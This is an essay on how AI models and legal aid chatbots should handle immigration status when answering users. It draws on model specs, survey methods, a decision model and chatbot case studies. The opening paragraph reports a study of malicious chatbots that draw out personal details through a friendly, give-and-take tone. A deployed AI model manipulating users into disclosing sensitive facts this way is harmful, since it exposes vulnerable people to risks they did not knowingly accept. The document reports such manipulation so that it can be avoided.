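A friendly tone can also draw out more than a user would choose to share. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal details and found that the most effective ones used a sociable, give-and-take style. People revealed a lot to them while remaining largely unaware of the risk. Pham and Garcia recommend an empathetic tone for immigrants who have been through trauma, but also want the chatbot to say at the start that it is not human. An assistant can be kind about the violence without saying "I'm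 so sorry, you can tell me anything" and then asking about immigration status, which would encourage trust that the company's storage rules don't justify.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is the company's public description of how its models should behave. When information is missing, the October 2025 version allows a model to ask for details, state its assumptions, make an informed guess or say what would improve the answer. Under the spec, the model should usually attempt the request first and then say what else would help, unless a wrong assumption would have too serious consequences or the task is too unclear.

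In OpenAI's examples, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model can ask which team they mean or cover several. If its memory shows that the user follows the San Francisco team, it can go straight to that roster.

OpenAI tells the model to weigh the user's time, the delay and the computing that a question takes, but not the danger of having the answer on record. The Spec's privacy section covers requests for private information about people, such as a mayor's personal phone number. Neither that section nor the guidance on asking questions covers how to ask users for sensitive facts about themselves. The closest guidance is about sensitive actions, such as sending data to an outside company. Before asking the user to confirm such an action,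 the model should explain what information it will send and who will receive it, so that the user can give informed consent. An assistant should give a similar explanation when it asks about immigration status.

An assistant should never ask about immigration status to decide whether to refuse a request, because a user who thinks the wrong answer will end the conversation has a reason to lie. The same rule applies to asking about a user's intent when a request might be harmful.

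OpenAI has since revised the Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* summarise an August 2026 update covering teenagers, false premises and clearer statements of what models can do, along with some small changes. The summary does not mention clarifying questions or privacy.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, and that memory is one of the features it leaves out. Even if the model follows the Spec and asks carefully, ChatGPT's memory feature may save the user's reply, so the model should not promise that nobody will keep it.

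Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. It tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous and lists individual privacy among the values to weigh. It also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. For the Houston question, that exercise favours a conditional answer. The constitution does not appear to have a specific rule on asking users for sensitive facts about themselves, so both companies leave much of this decision to their models' judgment.

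### Wording the question

No published study appears to have tested how an assistant should word a question about immigration status. The techniques below are based on lawyers' practice, the research on clarifying questions and the risks involving the record.

Before asking about immigration status, the assistant should give the advice that applies to everyone. For example, it could say, "If you are in danger now, call 911, whatever your immigration status. I have one question after that, if you have time." This order also fits OpenAI's general preference for attempting an answer before asking questions.

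The assistant should say why the fact matters and that replying is optional. "It affects my answer" is too vague for a user to judge whether replying is worthwhile. A better version is "Some spouses can apply for legal status without their partner's help, so it would be useful to know if you are married, but you can skip this." The user then learns that the option exists even if they never reply. If they skip the question, the assistant should accept that and not ask again two messages later.

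An optional question at the end of a reply can also look like a hook to keep the user chatting. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted one of its models to use fewer teasing phrases such as "If you want…". The question looks less like a hook if the assistant says how answering it would help the user.

The assistant should ask for the fact that decides the answer. If a user asks about travel, "Is your trip outside the United States?" may make it unnecessary to ask about status. If a user is considering a guilty plea, the assistant could ask, "Has your lawyer checked what this plea would do to someone who is not a citizen?" Users can answer that without revealing whether they are citizens. But some deciding facts are as sensitive as status. "Have you ever been deported?" is a narrow question, but a yes could help prosecutors prove a crime. The assistant should explain how the answer would change if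 such a fact were true, without asking whether it is.

The assistant can group several statuses under one answer: "Reply A if everyone involved is a US citizen, or B if anyone isn't or you're unsure." A user who picks B could be undocumented, a citizen with a foreign partner, or someone worried about their mother's status. The assistant then knows to include the immigration section without learning whom it is for.

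The assistant can invite the user to ask a hypothetical question: "You can ask me about 'a person who missed a hearing' without telling me whether that is you." It then has to answer fully without asking, "Is this about you?" This gives only modest protection if the user has already described their own situation, since anyone who reads the whole chat may guess that the question is about them. The assistant should also write its reply about "a person", because "since you missed a hearing" would turn the hypothetical into a statement about the user.

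The assistant should mention temporary chats before it asks about immigration status, or at least in the same message, because the suggestion is no use once the user has answered. It could say, "If you don't want your answer in your chat history, you can open a temporary chat and ask me there." It should not call a temporary chat private or anonymous, since the company may still keep it for up to 30 days. It should also check that the product has temporary chats, since the same model may be running inside another company's app.

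Using all six at once would add a page of reassurance to a short question, and a long warning could frighten people who weren't worried. For most requests, it should be enough to answer first, give a reason for asking, and ask for one narrow fact. The hypothetical and the temporary chat are most useful when the user hesitates or the next question would be more sensitive.

### A survey method that hides the answer

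The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, developed a careful version of grouped choices. It wanted to estimate how many foreign-born people were undocumented without learning which of them were. Its 2006 report *Estimating the Undocumented Population* describes the method.

The survey first divides its respondents at random into two groups. An interviewer shows each person a card with several statuses sorted into boxes, and asks only which box theirs is in. The two groups see different cards. Both cards put "undocumented" in Box B, but they put different legal statuses beside it. In a simplified version with invented results, they might look like this:

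| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Card 1 | Green card: 22% | Citizen, valid visa, asylum or undocumented: 78% |
| Card 2 | Citizen, valid visa or asylum: 58% | Green card or undocumented: 42% |

The interviewer tells people who choose Box B that the researchers do not want to know which of its statuses applies to them. Nobody has to say "undocumented", and on Card 1 citizens and undocumented immigrants choose the same box.

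Box B on Card 1 contains everyone in Box A on Card 2, plus the undocumented. The cards were assigned at random, so the two groups should be alike, and the researchers can find the undocumented share by subtracting the Card 2 Box A share from the Card 1 Box B share: 78% − 58% = 20%. The other two boxes give the same result, 42% − 22% = 20%.

GAO found that most people who tried the cards did not object to choosing a box, but it was less sure that they chose the right one. It also estimated that a survey would need about 6,000 or more foreign-born respondents for a reasonably precise result, because subtracting one estimate from another combines the random error in both.

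The method works because the researchers never need to know any individual's status, but an assistant advising the Houston user does. If the user chooses Box B on Card 1, the assistant still cannot tell whether they are a citizen or undocumented, and the advice would be different in each case. The 20% figure describes the group and doesn't help decide what this user should do tonight.

The method also protects each person only partly. In the example, someone who chooses Box B has a 26% chance of being undocumented if they saw Card 1 (20 out of 78) and a 48% chance if they saw Card 2 (20 out of 42). Researchers avoid learning more by showing each person only one card. An assistant could easily remove that protection by asking a follow-up question. If the same person saw both cards and chose Box B each time, "undocumented" would be the only status that fit both answers.

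Other clues in a chat, such as a fear of the police or a question about an expired visa, could also point to one status within the box. An account usually links the reply to a name or an email address.

Assistants can still borrow the idea of asking about groups that are ordinary to belong to. When the purpose is advice, the groups should be based on what people need to know, and each should include some people with nothing to hide. The question "Would information for noncitizens or their families be useful?" meets both conditions. But the more closely a group matches one kind of advice, the more users reveal by choosing it. Choosing an option that applies only to people who returned after a deportation amounts to an admission, however gently the assistant words the option.

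### Two questions for the Houston user

A bad reply to the Houston question would be:

> Before I can help, I need to know your immigration status. Are you a citizen, a green card holder, a visa holder or undocumented?

This wording makes help depend on an answer, gives no reason for the question and doesn't mention that the user may decline. It also covers the user's whole status, when much of the advice depends on other facts. A user who truthfully answers "undocumented" has put the most sensitive fact on record, but that answer doesn't establish which route to legal status the assistant should explain or whether the police are likely to find a warrant.

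A better reply would be:

> If you are in danger now, you can call 911 whatever your immigration status. The National Domestic Violence Hotline, 1-800-799-7233, can help you find a shelter and plan a safe way to leave. If you are not a citizen and have ever missed an immigration hearing or had a deportation order, the police may find a warrant and call ICE. If you are safe for now, I suggest speaking to an immigration lawyer before you decide whether to call the police. I can say more if you tell me whether you are married to your partner and whether your partner is a US citizen or green card holder. Some people in that position can apply for legal status without involving the police and without their partner knowing. Other victims may be able to apply for a visa if they help the police. You can skip my question, and you do not need to tell me your own status. This chat is not legally protected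 like a conversation with a lawyer, and your partner could read it if they use this phone.

The user now has the urgent advice and knows about both routes to legal status, so they lose little by not answering. If they say they are married to a citizen, the assistant can explain what a self-petition involves and which papers to copy before leaving home. If they are not married, it can explain how police certification works for the crime victims' visa. A citizen can ignore the question or say they only want to know about protective orders.

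The better question takes longer to read, and the reply still leaves a hint about the user's status and a fact about the partner on record. Some users will read "you do not need to tell me your own status" and type "I have no papers" anyway. The assistant should then use the information without repeating it, and tell the user once how to delete the chat and any saved memory. Asking how they entered the country would only add to the record, and a lawyer can ask that in confidence.

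## When is asking better than inferring or covering both cases?

Even a well-worded question about immigration status can drive some users away and put a sensitive fact on record. A small decision model can illustrate when the benefit of better advice outweighs these risks. Its numbers are hypothetical because nobody has measured most of them for AI assistants.

### Asking first

Suppose a conditional answer is worth V points to the average user, and an answer tailored to their status is worth V + G. The assistant asks about status before giving any advice. A share q of users leave without any, and the rest answer truthfully. The chance that a user is undocumented is p, the chance that a disclosure reaches immigration enforcement is r, and the harm if it does is H.

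Only undocumented users face that harm in the model, so the expected harm per user who answers is p × r × H. Asking first is then worth (1 − q)(V + G − prH) on average, while the conditional answer is worth V. Asking first wins when

(1 − q)(G − prH) > qV

The left side is the net gain to users who stay, and the right side is the loss to users who leave.

Suppose V = 100, G = 10, p = 0.3, r = 0.0001 and H = 10,000. The expected harm is 0.3 points, so users who stay gain 9.7 points on average. Asking first is better only if q, the share of users who leave, is below about 8.8% (9.7 ÷ 109.7). If one user in ten leaves, asking does more harm than good, even though the other nine get better advice.

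If tailoring is worth 40 points, the limit on q rises to about 28%. But a model that applies immigration law badly may add little once it knows the user's status, so even 10 could be generous. A larger r lowers the limit:

| Chance that a disclosure reaches enforcement | Limit on q if G = 10 | Limit on q if G = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.8% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.5% | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | Asking never wins | 9% |

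Multiplying H by ten has the same effect as multiplying r by ten. An H of 10,000 means that a deportation is 100 times as bad as losing the whole answer. For someone who would be separated from their children or face persecution, 1,000 times as bad might be more accurate. No published case shows immigration officers using an AI chat to deport someone, so an r of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for now. But r has to include the risk for as long as the record exists, which could be years.

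Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning a fact before acting the "value of information". In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a rule based on this idea. The model generates the user's possible replies, estimates how much each would improve its decision, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In tests that included medical diagnosis and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

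The rule counts the user's time and effort against asking, but not the chance that the user leaves or that someone else reads the reply. Under this rule, a more serious decision justifies more questions. But when a question can drive the user away, a more serious problem also raises V, what the user loses by leaving.

### Who gains and who loses

The calculation so far assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. In the US census experiment, however, the households most likely to include undocumented people reacted most strongly to a citizenship question. Suppose 20% of undocumented users leave and only 3% of everyone else. The overall rate is 8.1%, which is under the limit, and asking first still wins on average:

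| | Conditional answer | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented users (30%) | 100 | 87.2 |
| Everyone else (70%) | 100 | 106.7 |
| Average | 100 | 100.9 |

A company that tracked only the average would keep the question, even though undocumented users would lose almost 13 points each and everyone else would get only slightly better advice.

An expected-value sum can also hide how unevenly harm falls within a group. If a million users answered the question, the original numbers imply that 300,000 undocumented people would disclose their status and 30 of those disclosures would reach enforcement. The million users would gain 10 million points in total, and the 30 people would lose 300,000 points. Asking comes out far ahead, but only on the assumption that enough small improvements for other people can make up for someone's deportation.

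Someone who defends adding up the harms could reply that conditional answers also harm people, such as an abused wife who doesn't recognise that she could apply for legal status on her own, and that refusing to add up the harms wouldn't help her. This is a good reply, but it doesn't justify relying on the overall average. A fairer test is whether undocumented users gain as a group. With the original numbers, they gain only if fewer than about 8.3% of them leave.

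Even that test doesn't help the 30 people. The risk to them is easier to defend if they knowingly accepted it, so the assistant needs to explain what could happen to a user's answer before asking.

### Inferring

An assistant that infers the user's status does not lose anyone to a question, but it can be wrong. Suppose it is right with probability a, and a wrong guess costs the user W points. Inferring beats a conditional answer when

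aG > (1 − a)W

With G = 10 and W = 60, the assistant must be right more than about 86% of the time (60 ÷ 70). Guesses based on language and fear are unlikely to reach that. In the earlier example of 1,000 people writing in Spanish, an assistant that labelled everyone who feared the police as undocumented was right in 76% of cases, and one that assumed nobody was undocumented was right in 80%. By contrast, an assistant that assumes a person preparing for a naturalisation interview has a green card should easily exceed 86%.

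Accuracy alone can be misleading if one kind of error is worse. Suppose treating an undocumented user as a citizen does 120 points of harm, and treating anyone else as undocumented does 20. Assuming that nobody is undocumented then does an average of 24 points of harm per user, while the guess based on fear does 12.8, despite being less accurate. Both still do worse than a conditional answer, because correct guesses add only about 8 points of benefit per user.

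Asking can beat inferring when few users leave. If 5% leave, asking is worth about 104 points, and an assistant that inferred status would have to be right about 92% of the time to match that. W is much smaller when the user can easily correct a wrong guess, so inferring works better when the assistant tells the user which state it assumes they live in than when it silently guesses their immigration status.

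### Answering first, then offering to tailor

The main drawback of asking first is that some users leave without an answer. An assistant can avoid most of this loss by giving the conditional answer first and then offering to tailor it. A user who leaves then still gets V. If 20% of users leave, asking first is worth about 88 points and answering first is worth about 108. The offer adds value however many users ignore it, as long as G is greater than the expected harm from disclosure.

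These figures make the offer look slightly better than it is. A user who has read a good conditional answer may already have found the part that applies to them, which makes G smaller. The longer reply also takes time to read.

The assistant can make the offer without mentioning the user's own status. *Immigration / Migrant Status / Refugee Status Questions*, from SIREN, a research network at the University of California, San Francisco, collects examples from health screening tools. One tool asks, "Are you interested in receiving resources about immigration concerns?" A citizen with an undocumented mother could comfortably say yes to that. Another asks patients whether they are scared of getting in trouble because of their legal status, and saying yes comes close to admitting that they are undocumented.

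Answering first can still fail if the question makes the Houston user think calling 911 is dangerous, and so not act on the advice they just read. In the example above, the offer adds about 7.8 points per user. If it caused more than about 8% of users to lose the full value of the first answer, the assistant would do better to leave it out.

It also fails when the assistant has nothing useful to say without the missing fact. If V is 5 and G is 95, asking first is better unless about 95% of users leave. Few questions about immigration are like this, because the assistant can usually at least explain which facts matter.

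### An emergency and a form

In the Houston emergency, V is very high because it includes the advice to call 911 and a hotline number. G is modest because a conditional answer can mention the main risks and both routes to legal status. Even a small chance that the user leaves or is interrupted is therefore a strong reason not to ask first.

The violent partner is also more likely than ICE to read the chat. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that he learns the user's status from it, and that this does 500 points of harm. The expected harm is 1.5 points per user, five times the figure for enforcement. The assistant should therefore answer first. If the user mentions that he is in the next room, it should also leave out the offer to say more.

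Asking is better when the assistant is helping to fill in a form, because the form needs a single answer to each question. Citizenshipworks, a free online guide, explains the questions on the US citizenship application and enters the user's answers in the form, according to LawHelp's *Immigration Legal Help*. The user also plans to send these facts to the government, so telling the assistant adds less risk than it would in an ordinary chat. But the assistant should first check that the user has had advice on whether to apply, because an application can draw attention to an old conviction or deportation order.

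The assistant may be able to put off the question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies agents that continue with other work while they wait for a person to reply, and cites research that found the value of a clarification depends on when it arrives. When helping with a form, an assistant could complete the name, address and work history, then leave the status box for the user to fill in outside the chat. This works only if the user's status doesn't determine which form they need or which pages apply.

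### Legal aid chatbots

A legal aid organisation can do more with a user's answer than a general assistant, because one of its lawyers may take the case. It can also choose where the answer goes. Reclamo AI, a chatbot for New York workers whose employers have underpaid or mistreated them, shows how an organisation can wait to ask until a lawyer is involved. Justicia Lab, a nonprofit technology group, built the chatbot with the New York Legal Assistance Group. According to LawHelpNY, workers do not need to share their name or immigration status.

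Joshua Medina, Justicia Lab's legal director, describes the chatbot's design in *Episode 55* (2026) of Proof Over Precedent, a Harvard Law School podcast. A filter removes personal details, such as names and addresses, before a message reaches the AI. The answers are often conditional. For example, the chatbot might explain that some workers send their employer a letter demanding the money, then warn that this is riskier for people who are undocumented or not citizens. Lawyers wrote model answers for the chatbot to match. In one example, Medina describes cutting a three-page answer to about 150 words and asking whether the worker wants to know more. This is close to answering first and then offering to tailor the answer.

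Workers who want a lawyer are meant to move to an intake form on a separate system, which can accept personal details and pass them to a legal aid office. Medina and the interviewer expect attorney-client privilege to apply by then. A lawyer can ask about immigration status at that point, when the answer is most useful and better protected.

Medina reports that the chatbot matched the experts' answers more than 99% of the time in the team's own tests. This is encouraging, but it does not show whether undocumented workers trust the chatbot. Sources also differ on how it handles data. LawHelpNY says that it does not save users' information, while BK Reader's *New Workers Rights AI Tool Combats Wage Theft in New York* reports that it removes identifying details and deletes data every 48 hours. Using the chatbot through WhatsApp also leaves a copy of the conversation on the user's phone.

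In the model, better privacy has a small direct effect. Reducing r from 1 in 10,000 to zero raises the limit on q only from 8.8% to 9.1%. Better privacy could have a much larger effect by persuading users to stay, but only if they know about the protections and trust them.

The rules on who may practise law also favour conditional answers. Most US states let non-lawyers give general legal information but allow only lawyers to apply the law to a specific person's situation, as Escher and colleagues explain. "People with an old deportation order should see a lawyer first" is closer to general information than "You have a deportation order, so don't file this." Medina's team trained Reclamo AI to stay within this limit. General assistants often exceed it. Escher and colleagues classified 58.4% of the chatbot responses they collected as unauthorised legal practice.

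Pine Tree Legal Assistance in Maine runs its legal aid chatbot, Moose, on Google's AI and does not control what Google does with the data. Pine Tree's *Chatbot Privacy info & FAQs* therefore advises people not to give Moose their name, their contact details or the whole story of their legal problem. A chatbot like this should not ask about immigration status.

The Houston user may eventually have a local option in Navi, a public chatbot that Lone Star Legal Aid is developing to explain legal problems and refer people to help. Lone Star handles about 25,000 cases a year across 76 counties, according to Legal Services Corporation's *A Texas legal services organization built three AI chatbots*. Navi was not yet public in September 2026, when Ayala's *From Pilot to Practice* (2026) said that Lone Star had decided to run its AI on its own premises, partly to protect privacy. An outside AI company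 would then have no copy of the user's words, though the government could still demand them from Lone Star. Navi would need the user's county to make a referral, but it could leave questions about immigration status to the lawyers.

### Chatbots run by immigration authorities

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for green cards and citizenship, and belongs to the same government department as ICE. In December 2015 it launched a chatbot called Emma to answer general questions that its call centres were getting, according to USCIS (2015). Emma mostly draws on the agency's website and does not require personal details. FedScoop's *Citizenship office wants ‘Emma’ to help you* reports that it asks for a case and receipt number when it passes someone to a human agent. This is reasonable because a person with a receipt number has already sent the agency an application.

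The greater danger is that people tell Emma things it hasn't asked for. A case study from Notre Dame found records of users who volunteered personal information because they thought they had to, and argues that the agency's power over them probably adds to the pressure. Emma does not tell users that the conversation isn't confidential.

Paroff's *Who is Emma?* examines the government's 2017 privacy assessment, in which USCIS said it cleared the text of a chat with Emma when the session ended but kept technical data, including IP addresses, for two years. It kept conversations with human agents for 13 months, and staff could share them on a "need to know" basis. These periods may be out of date, because the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Enterprise Contact eXperience System* (2025) covers a newer system that combines phone calls, email, live chat and chatbots.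 In February 2026, USCIS was expanding its surveillance of immigrants' and citizens' social media, according to Malleck's interview for the newsroom Documented.

If these conditions raised r to 1 in 100, the expected harm would be 30 points, three times the value of tailoring in the original example. Asking would then do more harm than good, whether before or after answering, even if nobody left. The risk is hypothetical, but an immigration authority's chatbot gains little by asking strangers whether they are undocumented. It should give conditional answers, ask people not to describe their own situation, and refer them to independent legal help.

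Ireland's Department of Justice has used two chatbots. Erin answered questions about asylum, and Tara answers questions about citizenship and other immigration matters. The department told Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2023) that its pilot immigration chatbot gave rule-based answers and did not use a language model.

The asylum office closed its phone line in August 2024, and its automatic email reply suggested Erin, a chatbot, for urgent questions. Erin's answer about travelling home during an asylum claim, for example after a death in the family, explained how to request a travel document. It did not mention that officials often refuse permission to leave, according to immigration solicitor Wendy Lyon in Dublin Inquirer's *For “urgent” questions, the Department of Justice directs asylum seekers*. One asylum seeker said he did not want to speak to a chatbot at all, so an assistant would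 not get the chance to ask a user like him anything.

The department had retired Erin by November 2025 and rebuilt Tara with Microsoft's Copilot AI. The justice minister said the new assistant draws only on the immigration service's website and does not process personal data, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*. This protects privacy, but Tara still has to explain how the rules differ by status. In a test, it answered that any adult who had "legally lived in Ireland" for five years could apply for citizenship. Years on a student permission do not count, even though students live there legally, as the Dublin Inquirer's *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?* points out. Tara could have corrected its answer by adding a sentence about this exception, without asking about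 the user's status.

Another test question described someone who used to have long-term residence and had recently become an EU citizen. Tara suggested that they apply for the right to stay as a family member of an EU citizen. Officials had marked this answer as correct, but Lyon said that the person probably did not need to apply for anything. The chatbot already had the deciding fact and still gave the wrong advice, so asking for it would not have helped.

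The Immigration Service Delivery's *Chatbot (‘Tara’) Disclaimer* tells people that they use Tara's information at their own risk. Dublin Inquirer's *Chatbots considered for providing legal counselling to people seeking asylum, documents suggest* describes a more ambitious possible use, in which general answers would rarely be enough. The chatbot would have to ask why the person fled and how they travelled, so it would matter a great deal whether the officials deciding the claim could read the replies.

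### Always ask, never ask, or let the user decide

The best argument for always asking is that people cannot ask about options they have never heard of. MacArthur Foundation's *Tool helps immigrants understand rights, access legal aid* cites studies indicating that more than 1.5 million undocumented immigrants in the United States may have a legal way to stay without knowing it. The foundation supported immi, a free online tool that interviews people about their circumstances and explains their options and the risks. A good interviewer can find a route to legal status that the user would have missed in a list. Asking everyone also means the assistant doesn't choose whom to question based on their name or language.

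However, people who begin immi's interview have chosen to be screened, unlike someone who asks an assistant about the police. Immigration Advocates Network's *immi one year in* (2018) reports that immi had more than 100,000 visitors in its first year and that nearly half tried the interview. The others may have come only to read, so these figures don't show how many people the questions deterred. But although immi is designed for screening, it lets people browse its legal information without answering questions, as LawHelpMN's *Immi.org* explains. A general assistant could tell users about immi instead of conducting the interview itself.

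The main argument for never asking is that users cannot take back a disclosure. They answer under today's laws and company policies, but the record may still exist after both have changed. A ban on asking would also be simple to explain, and a company could easily test whether its assistant followed it.

An assistant that cannot ask about immigration status may guess it instead, and a company would find guesses much harder to detect than questions. A strict ban on asking would also stop the assistant from helping with some forms, or from asking an abused wife whether her husband is a citizen.

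One reason to let the user decide is that they know things the assistant does not, such as whether their partner reads their phone or whether ICE already has their details. They may also have different priorities. Medina describes a worker who has a valid wage claim but does not want to give a government office their address. Medina thinks the worker should be able to make that choice even if their lawyer disagrees. An assistant can respect that choice by giving a conditional answer and not pressing the user if they leave a question unanswered.

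Making the question optional helps only to the extent that the user understands the choice. Many people do not know who can read their chats, and a frightened person may treat an optional question as compulsory. Some of Emma's users apparently felt obliged to disclose information without being asked anything.
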